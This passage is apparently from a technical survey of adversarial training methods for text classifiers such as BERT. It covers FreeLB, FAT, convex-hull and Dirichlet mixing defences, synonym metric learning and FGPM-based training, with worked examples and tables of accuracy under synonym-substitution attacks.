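This is the same update that ordinary training would make on a batch $K$ times as large, containing $K$ perturbed versions of every text. With 32 texts and $K=3$, each update uses 96 inputs. These are less varied than 96 different texts, since the three versions of each text lie close together. However, all the gradients are computed with the same model parameters, so they don't become outdated as they do in FreeAT.

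The sum stops at $\delta_{K-1}$, so FreeLB computes $\delta_K$ but never trains on it. In the earlier two-number example, with a limit of 0.5 and steps of 0.3, the perturbation went from zero to $(0.18, 0.24)$ and then to $(0.354, 0.354)$. FreeLB with $K=3$ would train on all three points. PGD with two ascent steps would also use three passes, but would train only on $(0.354, 0.354)$. With equal computation, the two methods train on the same final perturbation, but FreeLB also averages in the weaker ones, including a starting point that is only random noise.

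That matters when $K$ is small, and Zhu and colleagues used only two or three steps. With two steps, half of each update comes from texts with random noise added and half from the same texts after one ascent step. On SST-2, the random start was more than three times as long as a step, so most of the perturbation was random.

### Does FreeLB flatten the loss?

Zhu and colleagues judged FreeLB mainly by its scores on unmodified text, which it raised slightly. Their test of how far the loss can rise close to a text, described earlier for PGD training, also covered FreeLB. The table gives the median rise and the loss before the perturbation, both in units of $10^{-4}$:

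| Dataset | Ordinary training | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 5.1 (from 4.5) | 4.7 (from 6.2) | 3.0 (from 4.1) |
| CoLA | 6.1 (from 5.2) | 128.2 (from 436.1) | 1.4 (from 7.2) |
| MRPC | 102 (from 19) | 57 (from 54) | 36 (from 27) |

FreeLB has the smallest rise in loss on all three datasets. PGD's large rise on CoLA is partly due to that model's lower confidence. When a classifier is confident and correct, its loss nearly equals the probability it gives to the wrong labels. That probability started at about 4% for PGD's CoLA model, compared with about 0.05% after ordinary training, so the same change inside the network would raise the PGD model's loss by much more. As a share of the starting loss, the rise on CoLA was about 117% after ordinary training, 29% after PGD and 19% after FreeLB. On MRPC, PGD does slightly better than FreeLB by this measure. These percentages are rough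 because each divides one median by another, but they suggest that the two methods flatten the loss by similar amounts.

All the rises in the table are also far too small to change an answer. With two possible labels, the prediction flips when the loss passes 0.69, or about 6,900 in the table's units. But some texts were much more sensitive than the median, and an attacker would succeed most easily on these. On CoLA, the standard deviation of the rise was 13,118 after ordinary training, 1,300 after PGD and 1,392 after FreeLB, so PGD and FreeLB look similar on the sensitive texts too.

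Zhu and colleagues did not test a synonym attack. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, later trained BERT with both methods, using five steps and ten epochs, and attacked the models with TextFooler. Accuracy under attack was as follows:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 24.5% | 26.3% | 29.5% |
| AG News | 20.5% | 37.2% | 32.3% |
| QNLI | 5.3% | 28.1% | 23.3% |
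| SST-2 | 10.8% | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| MRPC | 6.4% | 6.9% | 8.2% |

In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Only the gaps between PGD and FreeLB on AG News and QNLI are larger than sampling error, and both favor PGD. So although FreeLB's loss rises less close to a text, FreeLB was no better at resisting word replacements, which usually lie much further away.

### Counting the passes

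Forward-backward passes take up most of the training time, so counting them gives a fair estimate of cost. The table includes fast adversarial training (FAT), a single-step method for text:

| Method | Passes per text in each epoch | Most ascent steps in a perturbation used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0 |
| PGD with $K$ steps | $K+1$ | $K$ |
| FreeLB with $K$ steps | $K$ | $K-1$ |
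| FAT | 2 | 1 |

FreeLB takes $K$ passes where $K$-step PGD takes $K+1$. This saves 25% when $K=3$ but only about 3% when $K=30$, so it makes little difference to variants that take many steps, such as FreeLB++. FreeLB still takes $K$ times as many passes as ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues count $K$-step PGD as $K$ passes, leaving out the final one that updates the model, and by that count FreeLB saves nothing.

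Measured times agree fairly well with these counts. Liu and colleagues timed one epoch on IMDB at 1,059 seconds for ordinary training, 4,457 for FreeLB and 5,664 for PGD. Based on the counts, with five steps FreeLB should take 5 times as long as ordinary training and PGD 6 times as long. The actual ratios were 4.2 and 5.3, perhaps because some work, such as loading the texts and applying the update, isn't repeated with each pass. FreeLB took 20% to 22% less time than PGD on the three datasets they timed, slightly better than the expected 17%.

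### FAT: a single step with a memory

Shafahi and colleagues note that single-step training on images produces classifiers that resist single-step attacks but not PGD. *SORA* calls this problem "catastrophic overfitting" and includes single-step training mainly to show whether other methods avoid it.

Yang, Liu and He (2024) argued in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* that extra steps are mostly redundant for text. For each of 1,000 IMDB reviews, they built a single-step and a multi-step perturbation and compared the signs of their components. More than 90% of the signs matched, both for a BERT model with ordinary fine-tuning and for one trained with PGD, whereas unrelated perturbations would match about half the time. If all components had the same magnitude, 90% agreement would mean a cosine similarity of 0.8 between the two perturbations. Agreement should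 be lower for larger perturbations, because the gradient can change direction more over a longer distance.

They also found that a text's perturbation changes little from one epoch to the next, with between 77% and 97% of the signs staying the same. FAT uses this to choose a starting point. If $\delta'$ is the text's perturbation from the previous epoch and $N$ is how many numbers it contains, the new perturbation starts at

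$$\delta_0=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,U(0,\varepsilon_0)\odot\operatorname{sign}(\delta').$$

This formula keeps the old signs and gives each number a new random size of up to $\varepsilon_0/\sqrt N$. One pass then provides the gradient $g$ for a single ascent step,

$$\delta=\delta_0+\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},$$

and a second pass on $X+\delta$ updates the model. FAT has no projection.

*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already reused perturbations between epochs for images. FreeAT instead builds up a perturbation during repeated passes on the same batch. Reuse between epochs needs some storage. According to the FAT paper, IMDB's 25,000 training reviews average 268 words, and BERT's embeddings have 768 numbers each, so FAT has to store about 5 billion signs, or roughly 0.6 gigabytes at one bit each.

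FAT's perturbations are very small. Yang and colleagues set $\varepsilon_0$ to 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, which makes the starting perturbation about 0.03 long and the step 0.2 long. If the step were spread equally over the 268 words of an average review, each word would move by 0.012. That is far less than the usual distance between neighboring words in BERT, so FAT never trains on anything close to a synonym, and any protection must come from making the model less sensitive in general.

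Accuracy under TextFooler was highest at a perturbation size of $\varepsilon=0.2$, changed little between 0.1 and 0.4, and fell significantly as $\varepsilon$ grew towards 1.0. Clean accuracy also fell at the larger sizes, most of all on QNLI.

### Results under attack

The final version of the work, by Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, adds RoBERTa, TAVAT results on QNLI and a fourth dataset, DBPedia, which has 560,000 training texts in 14 classes. Each accuracy under TextFooler comes from 800 test texts:

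| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | PGD | FAT, random start | FAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 24.5%* | 26.3%* | 67.3% | 70.8% |
| BERT, AG News | 20.5%* | 37.2%* | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| BERT, QNLI | 5.3%* | 28.1%* | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| BERT, DBPedia | 19.0% | 66.5% | 90.8% | 92.0% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 14.5% | 49.4% | 71.0% | 74.4% |

The asterisks mark figures that Yang and colleagues copied from Liu and colleagues. FAT improved results under attack, and its accuracy on unmodified text was within 0.5 points of ordinary training in every row.

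Most of the benefit came without reusing the previous epoch's signs. Starting from those signs rather than random noise added between 1.2 and 3.5 points, which is within sampling error for any one row. The direction was fairly consistent, though: across TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, reusing the signs helped in 13 of 15 comparisons, and both exceptions were on AG News.

FAT was also more accurate than PGD under the other two attacks. On IMDB with BERT, FAT scored 55.1% under BERT-Attack and 75.0% under TextBugger, while the copied PGD figures were 21.3% and 52.3%. On DBPedia, where Yang and colleagues trained both models themselves, FAT scored 81.3% and 92.9%, and PGD scored 51.8% and 79.9%.

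GBDA, which uses the model's gradients, was a harder test. It cut the accuracy of ordinarily trained BERT to 0.4% on both IMDB and AG News and to 16.3% on QNLI. With FAT, accuracy under this attack was 46.8% on IMDB, 26.5% on AG News and 42.3% on QNLI. Flooding-X stops the training loss from falling below a chosen floor instead of using perturbations. Liu and colleagues measured a basic version of this technique and found that it added only 2% to 5% to training time. Flooding-X was less accurate than FAT on IMDB (40.0%) and AG News (16.3%) but more accurate on QNLI (47.8%).

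FAT and Flooding-X gave little protection against MAYA, an attack that rephrases whole sentences as well as replacing words. On IMDB, accuracy under MAYA was 8.8% with FAT and 9.3% with Flooding-X, compared with 4.3% with ordinary training.

Yang and colleagues also compared FAT with a method by Dong, Liu and colleagues that builds its perturbations from the embeddings of known synonyms. With RoBERTa on IMDB, FAT's accuracy under TextFooler was 74.4%, compared with 51.9% for the synonym-based method. FAT was also more accurate when both methods were trained for the same amount of time, at all three durations compared. After about five hours, FAT had an accuracy of 30.9%. The synonym-based method had 2.3%, which was below the 14.5% for ordinary training.

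### Longer training explains most of FAT's lead

The comparison on IMDB gives PGD and FAT equal numbers of passes. PGD ran for ten epochs with six passes per text, and FAT ran for 30 epochs with two:

$$25{,}000\times10\times6=25{,}000\times30\times2=1{,}500{,}000.$$

This is a sensible comparison for a developer with a fixed computing budget. But FAT's model got three times as many updates, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of taking one step from the effect of training for longer.

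In shorter runs of ten epochs, FAT's accuracy under TextFooler was 37.8% on IMDB, 37.1% on AG News and 29.1% on QNLI. The copied PGD figures for ten epochs are 26.3%, 37.2% and 28.1%. FAT therefore roughly matched PGD on AG News and QNLI at the same number of epochs, with a third of the passes. Its large lead on those two datasets appeared only with the extra 20 epochs.

Yang and colleagues also trained PGD on IMDB for 30 epochs, and its accuracy ended slightly above that of FAT with a random start and slightly below that of full FAT. If those FAT models match the ones in the table, PGD's accuracy must have been between 67.3% and 70.8%, far above the copied figure of 26.3%. PGD needed 4.5 million passes, three times as many as FAT. At least on this dataset, taking one step instead of five lost very little robustness over the same number of epochs and saved two thirds of the computation.

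The papers don't show how much of the improvement would have come from longer training without perturbations, because the ordinary models were trained for only ten epochs. Liu and colleagues found that their method made BERT about as robust on SST-2 after five epochs as ordinary fine-tuning did by its last epoch, which suggests that ordinary models also gain some resistance as they train. An ordinary model trained for 30 epochs would have been a useful control, and one trained for 60 would have used the same number of passes as FAT.

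The copied figures are also a problem. Yang and colleagues built on Liu and colleagues' code and tested the same number of texts, so the settings were similar. But the other methods did much better when Yang and colleagues ran them on RoBERTa than in the copied BERT results. On IMDB, PGD improved on ordinary training by 34.9 points rather than 1.8, and TAVAT, the token-aware method described earlier, improved on it by 52.3 points rather than 3.1. This reduced FAT's lead over TAVAT from 43.2 points to 7.6. Flooding-X led PGD by 14 points on IMDB in the copied results but trailed it in both new comparisons, by 4.6 points with RoBERTa on IMDB and by 37.9 points with BERT on DBPedia.

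RoBERTa and BERT may respond differently to the same training, so this doesn't prove that the copied figures are too low. Still, FAT's 25-point lead over PGD with RoBERTa is better evidence than its 44.5-point lead with BERT, because one team trained and tested both RoBERTa models. However, that team trained FAT for 30 epochs and PGD for ten.

### Reusing a perturbation for several epochs

The 2024 preprint also tested a cheaper variant, FAT-$I$, which the 2025 version leaves out. FAT-$I$ builds a new perturbation for each text only once every $I$ epochs and reuses it unchanged in between. An epoch with new perturbations takes two passes per text and any other epoch takes one, so the average is $1+1/I$. Accuracy under TextFooler was as follows:

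| Method | Average passes per text in each epoch | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAT | 2 | 70.8% | 62.3% | 48.3% |
| FAT-2 | 1.5 | 68.8% | 60.4% | 48.4% |
| FAT-3 | 1.33 | 64.0% | 60.1% | 45.8% |

FAT-2 cut the computation by a quarter with no loss larger than sampling error. FAT-3 cut it by a third but lost 6.8 points on IMDB, and 12 points there under BERT-Attack. FAT-$I$ also needs more storage because it keeps the whole perturbation rather than just the signs. For IMDB, that would take about 21 gigabytes at 32 bits per number.

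In these results, embedding perturbations seem to remain useful for two or three epochs, at least on AG News and QNLI, whereas altered texts generated only once were of little use in the early discrete experiments. Reuse may still have a drawback in long runs, even for standard FAT. On IMDB, FAT's accuracy under attack fell slightly between 30 and 40 epochs, and Yang and colleagues suspect the perturbations had become too similar from one epoch to the next, so the model overfitted to them.

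## Can the training region be shaped to fit a word's synonyms?

The ball used in PGD training allows shifts of the same length in every direction. The shifts from a word to eight synonyms span at most eight of the 768 dimensions in BERT's embedding space, so nearly all of the ball lies in directions where the attacker has no word to use. At the usual size limits, the synonyms also lie outside the ball. A defender with a synonym list can make the training region fit the synonyms better, either by building it from the listed words or by moving their embeddings closer together.

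### The convex hull

The convex hull of a word and its synonyms is the set of all weighted averages of their embeddings:

$$C(w)=\Big\{\sum_j \beta_j\,e(w_j)\;:\;\beta_j\ge 0,\ \sum_j\beta_j=1\Big\},$$

where the $w_j$ are the word itself and its synonyms, and the $\beta_j$ are the weights. For two words the hull is the line between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. Putting all the weight on one word gives that word's embedding, so the hull contains every synonym. No smaller convex region does.

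Suppose "funny" has three synonyms and each embedding has two numbers, with "funny" at $(0,0)$, "comical" at $(1.0,0.2)$, "amusing" at $(0.8,-0.4)$ and "laughable" at $(0.6,0.8)$. The smallest ball centered on "funny" that contains all three synonyms has a radius of 1.02 and an area of 3.27. The convex hull of the four points has an area of 0.62, or 19% of the ball's. The difference is much greater in a real model, where the hull is flat in most dimensions.

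Each word has its own hull, so the space a word can move in doesn't shrink as the text gets longer. Together the hulls contain every text an attacker could write from the same synonym list. Unlike with small balls, an embedding attacker is therefore at least as strong as a word-replacing one, provided that the search finds the worst point and the word-replacing attacker keeps to the list.

Most points in the hull still match no word. This would hardly matter if the loss were linear across the hull, because the loss at any mixture of words would then be a weighted average of the losses at those words, which can't exceed the largest of them. A mixture can have a higher loss than every listed word only where the loss is nonlinear.

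### ASCC: gradient ascent on the weights

Adversarial sparse convex combination (ASCC), the method that Dong, Liu and colleagues propose, searches the hull by changing the weights. It gives each word in the list an unrestricted score $\eta_j$ and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function:

$$\beta_j=\frac{e^{\eta_j}}{\sum_k e^{\eta_k}}.$$

These weights are always positive and add up to one, so the mixture can't leave the hull and the method needs no projection. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to a score is

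$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \eta_j}=\beta_j\,(s_j-\bar s),\qquad s_j=g\cdot e(w_j),$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the current mixture and $\bar s$ is the weighted average of the $s_j$. An ascent step raises the scores of words that lie further than average in the gradient's direction.

In the example, let the gradient be $(3,4)$ throughout and let all four words start with equal weights. The values of $s_j$ are 0 for "funny", 3.8 for "comical", 0.8 for "amusing" and 5.0 for "laughable", and their average is 2.4. A step of size 1 adds $0.25\times(5.0-2.4)=0.65$ to the score of "laughable" and $0.25\times(0-2.4)=-0.6$ to the score of "funny". The weights change as follows:

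| Word | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 25% | 12% | 6% |
| comical | 25% | 31% | 26% |
| amusing | 25% | 15% | 7% |
| laughable | 25% | 42% | 61% |

The first step moves the mixture from $(0.60, 0.15)$ to $(0.68, 0.34)$. With more steps it would approach "laughable", but training allows only a few, and on a curved loss the search may settle between words. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty from the loss during the search, in proportion to the entropy of the weights:

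$$H(\beta)=-\sum_j\beta_j\ln\beta_j.$$

Entropy is highest when the weights are equal (1.39 for four words) and zero when one word has all the weight, so the penalty favors mixtures close to a single real word. In the example, the penalty has no effect on the first step because the gradient of entropy is zero at equal weights. At the second step, a penalty with a coefficient of 1 would raise the weight of "laughable" to 65% instead of 61%. The model then trains on the resulting mixture.

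Dong, Liu and colleagues tested ASCC on IMDB and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The defence and the attacks used the same substitution lists, taken from Alzantot and colleagues. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, later retrained ASCC as a baseline, again with shared lists. On IMDB, their recurrent network's accuracy under the genetic attack was 1.6% after ordinary training and 76.8% after ASCC, while its clean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 84.3%.

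The hull reduces the search to at most nine weights per word instead of hundreds of coordinates, but each ascent step still needs a pass through the whole network. An epoch of ASCC on IMDB with BERT took 100 minutes, compared with 11 for ordinary training.

### DNE: random mixtures in training and in use

The Dirichlet neighborhood ensemble (DNE) also trains on mixtures, but starts from random ones and keeps mixing after training. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, describe the following procedure:

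1. For each word in a training text, list its synonyms and the synonyms of those synonyms.
2. Draw random weights for the list and replace the word's embedding with the weighted average.
3. Take three ascent steps on the weights, using a softmax as ASCC does, and train on the mixture from every step.
4. To classify a new text, draw 16 random mixtures of each word with its direct synonyms, run the model on all 16 versions and average the predicted probabilities, giving more weight to confident predictions.

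The first step uses the longer list because of the fourth step. After an attacker replaces "funny" with "laughable", the model mixes "laughable" with its own synonyms, some of which may not be synonyms of "funny", so training has to cover those words too.

The random weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, so they add up to one. Each word has a parameter $\alpha$. If all the parameters are close to zero, nearly all the weight falls on one word, and if they are very large, the mixture is close to the plain average. Zhou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.0 for direct synonyms and 0.5 for more distant ones, so each distant word gets half the weight of a direct synonym on average. But there can be many more distant words. If a word has eight synonyms and each of those has eight different synonyms, the distant words get 78% of the total weight on average, although real synonym lists overlap.

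The published formula for the third step can't be quite right. It subtracts the same number, the length of the gradient, from every score, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The method presumably uses the gradient itself, perhaps divided by its length.

Training on a mixture also updates the embedding of every word in it. Each embedding receives the mixture's gradient multiplied by that word's weight, so the synonyms' embeddings move in the same direction. Training on a single replacement moves only that word's embedding, so the distances between synonyms can grow.

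In the main experiments, the attackers and defenders again shared the lists of Alzantot and colleagues. The table compares DNE with training on texts altered by an attack and with a simpler method that replaces every word with a random synonym, both in training and in 16 test-time copies. Each accuracy under attack comes from 1,000 texts:

| Model and dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | PWWS | Genetic attack |
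|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, IMDB | Ordinary | 89.6% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| | Altered texts | 85.6% | 35.4% | 32.0% |
| | Random synonyms | 88.5% | 71.5% | 35.5% |
| | DNE | 87.5% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| Recurrent network, AG News | Ordinary | 92.2% | 48.8% | 11.9% |
| | Altered texts | 92.4% | 85.4% | 78.8% |
| | Random synonyms | 92.1% | 81.4% | 51.9% |
| | DNE | 92.0% | 91.2% | 89.4% |
| BERT, SNLI | Ordinary | 90.5% | 42.6% | 19.9% |
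| | Altered texts | 89.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| | Random synonyms | 89.9% | 72.7% | 27.0% |
| | DNE | 90.1% | 71.5% | 62.7% |

Replacing words with random synonyms works fairly well against PWWS, a greedy attack, but much worse against the genetic attack, which searches more widely. DNE does well against both. Its advantage is smallest with BERT, where it beats training on altered texts by 4.5 points under the genetic attack and by 3.3 points under PWWS, though the 3.3-point gap is within sampling error.

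Zhou and colleagues tested which parts of DNE matter by removing them one at a time when training a convolutional network, another older type of model, on IMDB. The full method reached 75.4% accuracy under the genetic attack. Accuracy fell to 30.4% without the synonyms of synonyms, 40.8% without the ascent steps, 62.6% without the joint embedding updates, and 66.0% without the averaging of 16 predictions. Removing both the synonyms of synonyms and the ascent steps lowered it to 17.0%. These results match those in the preprint, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), for a model with $\alpha=0.1$, so they probably describe an earlier setting than the main results.

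In the preprint, moving from the most concentrated mixture weights tested to the most spread-out raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 68.2% to 78.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 86.2% to 81.6%. Accuracy under PWWS hardly changed.

Starting the ascent from a random word on the longer list gave 54.6% accuracy under the genetic attack, while starting from a random mixture gave 78.2%. This comparison may not isolate the benefit of mixing. When one word has all the weight, $\beta_j(s_j-\bar s)$ is zero for every word on the list, so ascent through the softmax can't move. Unless the code gave the other words some weight, the model that started from single words was trained on random words with no search.

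### FTML: moving the synonyms together

If a word and its synonyms had the same embedding, replacing one with another would change nothing. Fast triplet metric learning (FTML), the method that Yang, Wang and He propose, trains the embeddings towards this and doesn't search for a worst case. It adds the following term to the ordinary loss, averaged over the words in a text:

$$\frac{1}{|S(w)|}\sum_{w'\in S(w)}d(w,w')\;-\;\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{\tilde w\in N}\min\big(d(w,\tilde w),m\big)+m.$$

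Here $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, $S(w)$ is the synonym set and $N$ is a random sample of other words. The first part pulls synonyms together, and the second pushes other words away until they are a distance $m$ from $w$. Yang, Wang and He set $m$ to 70% of the average distance between words before training, or about 1.04 for BERT.

They tested FTML with up to eight synonyms per word, all within 0.5 in counter-fitted vectors, and the attackers used the same definition. The results for BERT include Yelp-5, a set of reviews with five possible ratings, and Yahoo! Answers, which has ten topics:

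| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | PWWS | Genetic attack | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 92.4% | 16.6% | 8.1% | 11 |
| | ASCC | 81.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% | 100 |
| | FTML | 91.3% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 12 |
| Yelp-5 | Ordinary | 65.7% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 178 |
| | ASCC | 63.4% | 50.0% | 50.8% | 1,638 |
| | FTML | 63.0% | 55.4% | 55.1% | 183 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Ordinary | 77.0% | 20.7% | 10.3% | 371 |
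| | ASCC | 75.2% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 2,523 |
| | FTML | 74.8% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 384 |

FTML was more accurate under attack than ASCC on all three datasets and added less than 10% to BERT's training time. Part of its lead on IMDB may come from poor tuning of ASCC, which lost 11 points of clean accuracy there but only about 2 on the other datasets.

On Yahoo! Answers, FTML's accuracy was 70.0% under all four attacks in the study. This would be expected if the model barely distinguishes synonyms, since a better search would then find no more damaging substitutions. The protection also transfers with the embeddings. Yang, Wang and He froze embeddings that FTML had trained in a convolutional network and used them in a recurrent network with ordinary training. Its accuracy under PWWS on IMDB was 80.2%, compared with 1.9% for ordinary frozen embeddings.

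BERT splits less common words into pieces, which leaves no single embedding to pull towards a synonym. Yang, Wang and He therefore first added whole words to BERT's vocabulary until it covered the 50,000 most frequent words in the dataset, which increased it from 30,522 entries to 59,734. When it covered only the 30,000 most frequent words, accuracy under the PWWS attack was 64.7% instead of 81.2%.

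Pulling synonyms together can also erase real differences. "Substantial" belongs to two groups of synonyms whose other members don't mean the same thing. If every synonym pair had to coincide, "substantial" would merge the two groups, and other words with several meanings would merge more. Clean accuracy was lowest in tests without the part of the loss that pushes other words away. With that part included, "substantial" was on average 0.0004 from the other words in one group, 3.85 from those in the second and 6.69 from an unrelated group. Replacing "substantial" with a word from the first group therefore has almost no effect on the model's output, but a word from the second may still change it.

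### What a fixed list assumes

All three methods use the same synonyms for a word wherever it appears, even though "amusing" can replace "funny" in a film review but not in "the milk smells funny". Zhou and colleagues ran the genetic attack with and without a language model that rejects replacements unsuited to the sentence, and this filter removed 65% of the candidates on average. The filter measures how natural a word sounds, not whether it keeps the meaning, but the result suggests that much of a typical hull covers replacements a careful attacker wouldn't use. Training on them may lower clean accuracy without adding useful protection.

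The other assumption is that the defender knows the attacker's list. Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since nobody can control which synonyms an attacker uses, and their benchmark tests ASCC and DNE without that knowledge. Zhou and colleagues ran one such test of DNE, training on the usual lists and attacking with TextFooler, which builds its own. They report that DNE's average accuracy exceeded that of training on altered texts by 30.6% on AG News and 13.4% on IMDB, presumably in percentage points. They give only these differences, so the test supports DNE over the older method but doesn't show how much protection DNE lost when the lists no longer matched.

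## How can gradients pick real synonym replacements fast enough for training?

ASCC and DNE train on mixtures of synonyms. Training on real altered texts instead requires an attack fast enough to run repeatedly as the model changes. Wang and colleagues sped up the search by using the gradient to choose the synonyms, so one forward-backward pass replaces testing hundreds of trial texts.

The use of gradients to choose replacement words predates the fast gradient projection method (FGPM). *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) cites HotFlip, an attack from 2018, as an early example. But a replacement chosen this way from the whole vocabulary may change the meaning completely, so FGPM chooses only from listed synonyms.

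### The fast gradient projection method

FGPM attacks a text as follows:

1. For each word, list the words within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted vectors. The lists always refer to the original words, so repeated replacements at one position can't drift away from the original meaning.
2. Run a forward-backward pass on the current text to get the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to each word's embedding.
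3. Score every candidate $w'$ for every word $w_i$ by the dot product
$$s(w_i,w')=\big(e(w')-e(w_i)\big)\cdot g_i .$$
4. Find the best synonym for each word, then make only the replacement with the highest score in the whole text.
5. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise return to step 2, unless 25% of the words already differ from the original.

Suppose the gradient for one word is $(0.2,-0.5)$ and the word has three synonyms:

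| Shift to the synonym | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.3,\ 0.1)$ | $0.06-0.05$ | 0.01 |
| $(-0.1,\ -0.4)$ | $-0.02+0.20$ | 0.18 |
| $(0.4,\ -0.1)$ | $0.08+0.05$ | 0.13 |

FGPM picks the synonym that scores 0.18. The other high-scoring synonym is equally far from the original word, but its shift is less aligned with the gradient. If the best synonym for every other word scores below 0.18, FGPM makes this replacement and then computes new gradients.

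An older method by Papernot and colleagues (2016) compares only the signs of the shift and the gradient. In the example it would choose $(0.4,-0.1)$, the only shift whose signs both match, although its score is lower. Ignoring the sizes makes the attack much weaker. When Wang and colleagues restricted the older method to synonyms, it left a convolutional network (CNN) with 72.0% accuracy on AG News, while FGPM left it with 37.5%.

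### Where a linear estimate goes wrong

The score equals the rise in the loss only if the loss is linear between the two words. A better approximation adds a term for curvature:

$$L(X+\Delta)\approx L(X)+g\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. In the example, suppose the loss has a curvature of $-1$ along the shift $(-0.1,-0.4)$ and none in the perpendicular direction. The squared length of the shift is 0.17, so the extra term is $-0.085$ and the loss rises by 0.095 instead of 0.18. The shift $(0.4,-0.1)$ happens to be perpendicular, so it still raises the loss by 0.13 and would have been the better choice.

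Curvature also links replacements at different positions, so two that do little harm separately may do a lot together. FGPM recomputes the gradient after each replacement, so its later choices take the earlier ones into account, but it never makes a weak first replacement to prepare for a strong second one. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) argues that attacks with a wider search exploit such combinations, and it trains models with penalties on both slope and curvature. Its results don't show how much the curvature penalty helps. On Yahoo! Answers, it reports 90.7% accuracy for a CNN under one wide-search attack, compared with 67.3% for a slope penalty alone, but the 90.7% covers only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. That is about 57% of all texts, since the clean accuracy was 63.3%.

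The linear estimate doesn't seem to weaken FGPM much as an attack. Wang and colleagues compared it with the greedy search attack (GSA), which measures each candidate synonym's effect exactly by running the model on it. Accuracy was lower under FGPM than under GSA in all nine combinations of three networks and three datasets. They don't explain why the estimate did better than exact measurement. FGPM still missed some damaging combinations of synonyms, since accuracy was 2.5 to 11.5 points lower under the improved genetic attack.

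FGPM also has no filter for context or grammar. In a Yahoo! Answers question from a high school student who wants help with time management, it turned "student" into "schoolchildren" when attacking one network, and "doing" another course into "fact" another course when attacking a second. Against a third, replacing "management" with "governance" was enough to change the predicted topic from education to business. A model trained on FGPM's output therefore learns from a fair amount of broken English.

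### From days to hours

Wang and colleagues timed each attack on 200 texts. The table shows the results for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on AG News. The last column scales the times up to the dataset's 120,000 training texts:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Time for 200 texts | Time for the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGPM | 31.0% | 29 seconds | 4.8 hours |
| GSA | 35.0% | 643 seconds | 4.5 days |
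| Sign matching | 61.5% | 1,676 seconds | 12 days |
| PWWS | 30.0% | 28,203 seconds | 196 days |
| Improved genetic attack | 26.5% | 47,142 seconds | 327 days |

FGPM was about 22 times as fast as GSA and 970 times as fast as PWWS, but the gap depends heavily on the network. On the CNN, PWWS took 122 seconds and FGPM took 8, so FGPM was about 15 times as fast.

Even 4.8 hours is a lot to add to every epoch. On Yahoo! Answers, with 1.4 million longer training texts, the same calculation gives about 16 days per epoch for the LSTM. Wang and colleagues did train on that dataset, so they presumably attacked many texts at once or used fewer rounds, but they report times only for the attacks. Bouri and Saoud (2025) note in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* that training with fast attacks of this kind still takes much longer than ordinary training.

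### ATFL: training on FGPM's texts

The training method built on FGPM is called adversarial training with FGPM enhanced by logit pairing (ATFL). Logits are the raw scores that a classifier computes for the labels before turning them into probabilities. Logit pairing penalizes the model for giving different logits to a text and its altered version. The full loss is

$$\tilde L=\alpha L(x,y)+(1-\alpha)L(x_{\text{adv}},y)+\lambda\,\lVert F(x)-F(x_{\text{adv}})\rVert,$$

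where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the text that FGPM makes from $x$ using the current parameters, $F$ gives the logits, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.5.

For example, suppose a model with two labels gives the original text logits of $(2.0, 0.5)$ and the altered text logits of $(1.2, 1.0)$, with the correct label first. The two ordinary losses are 0.20 and 0.60, which average 0.40. The two pairs of logits are 0.94 apart, so the pairing term adds 0.47. Both predictions are correct, but more than half of the total loss comes from the difference between their logits.

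Wang and colleagues also tried several loss functions that other researchers had developed for images. The table gives accuracy on AG News under FGPM, on the same 200 texts for every method. "LSTM (two-way)" is a network that reads the text in both directions:

| Training | Includes the label loss on altered texts? | Clean accuracy, CNN | CNN | LSTM | LSTM (two-way) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 92.3% | 37.5% | 31.0% | 32.0% |
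| Plain adversarial training | Yes | 92.3% | 78.0% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| ATFL | Yes | 91.8% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 87.5% |
| MART | Yes | 91.2% | 74.5% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| MMA | If the original is classified correctly | 91.1% | 73.5% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| TRADES | No | 92.1% | 40.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | No | 91.7% | 38.5% | 41.0% | 46.0% |

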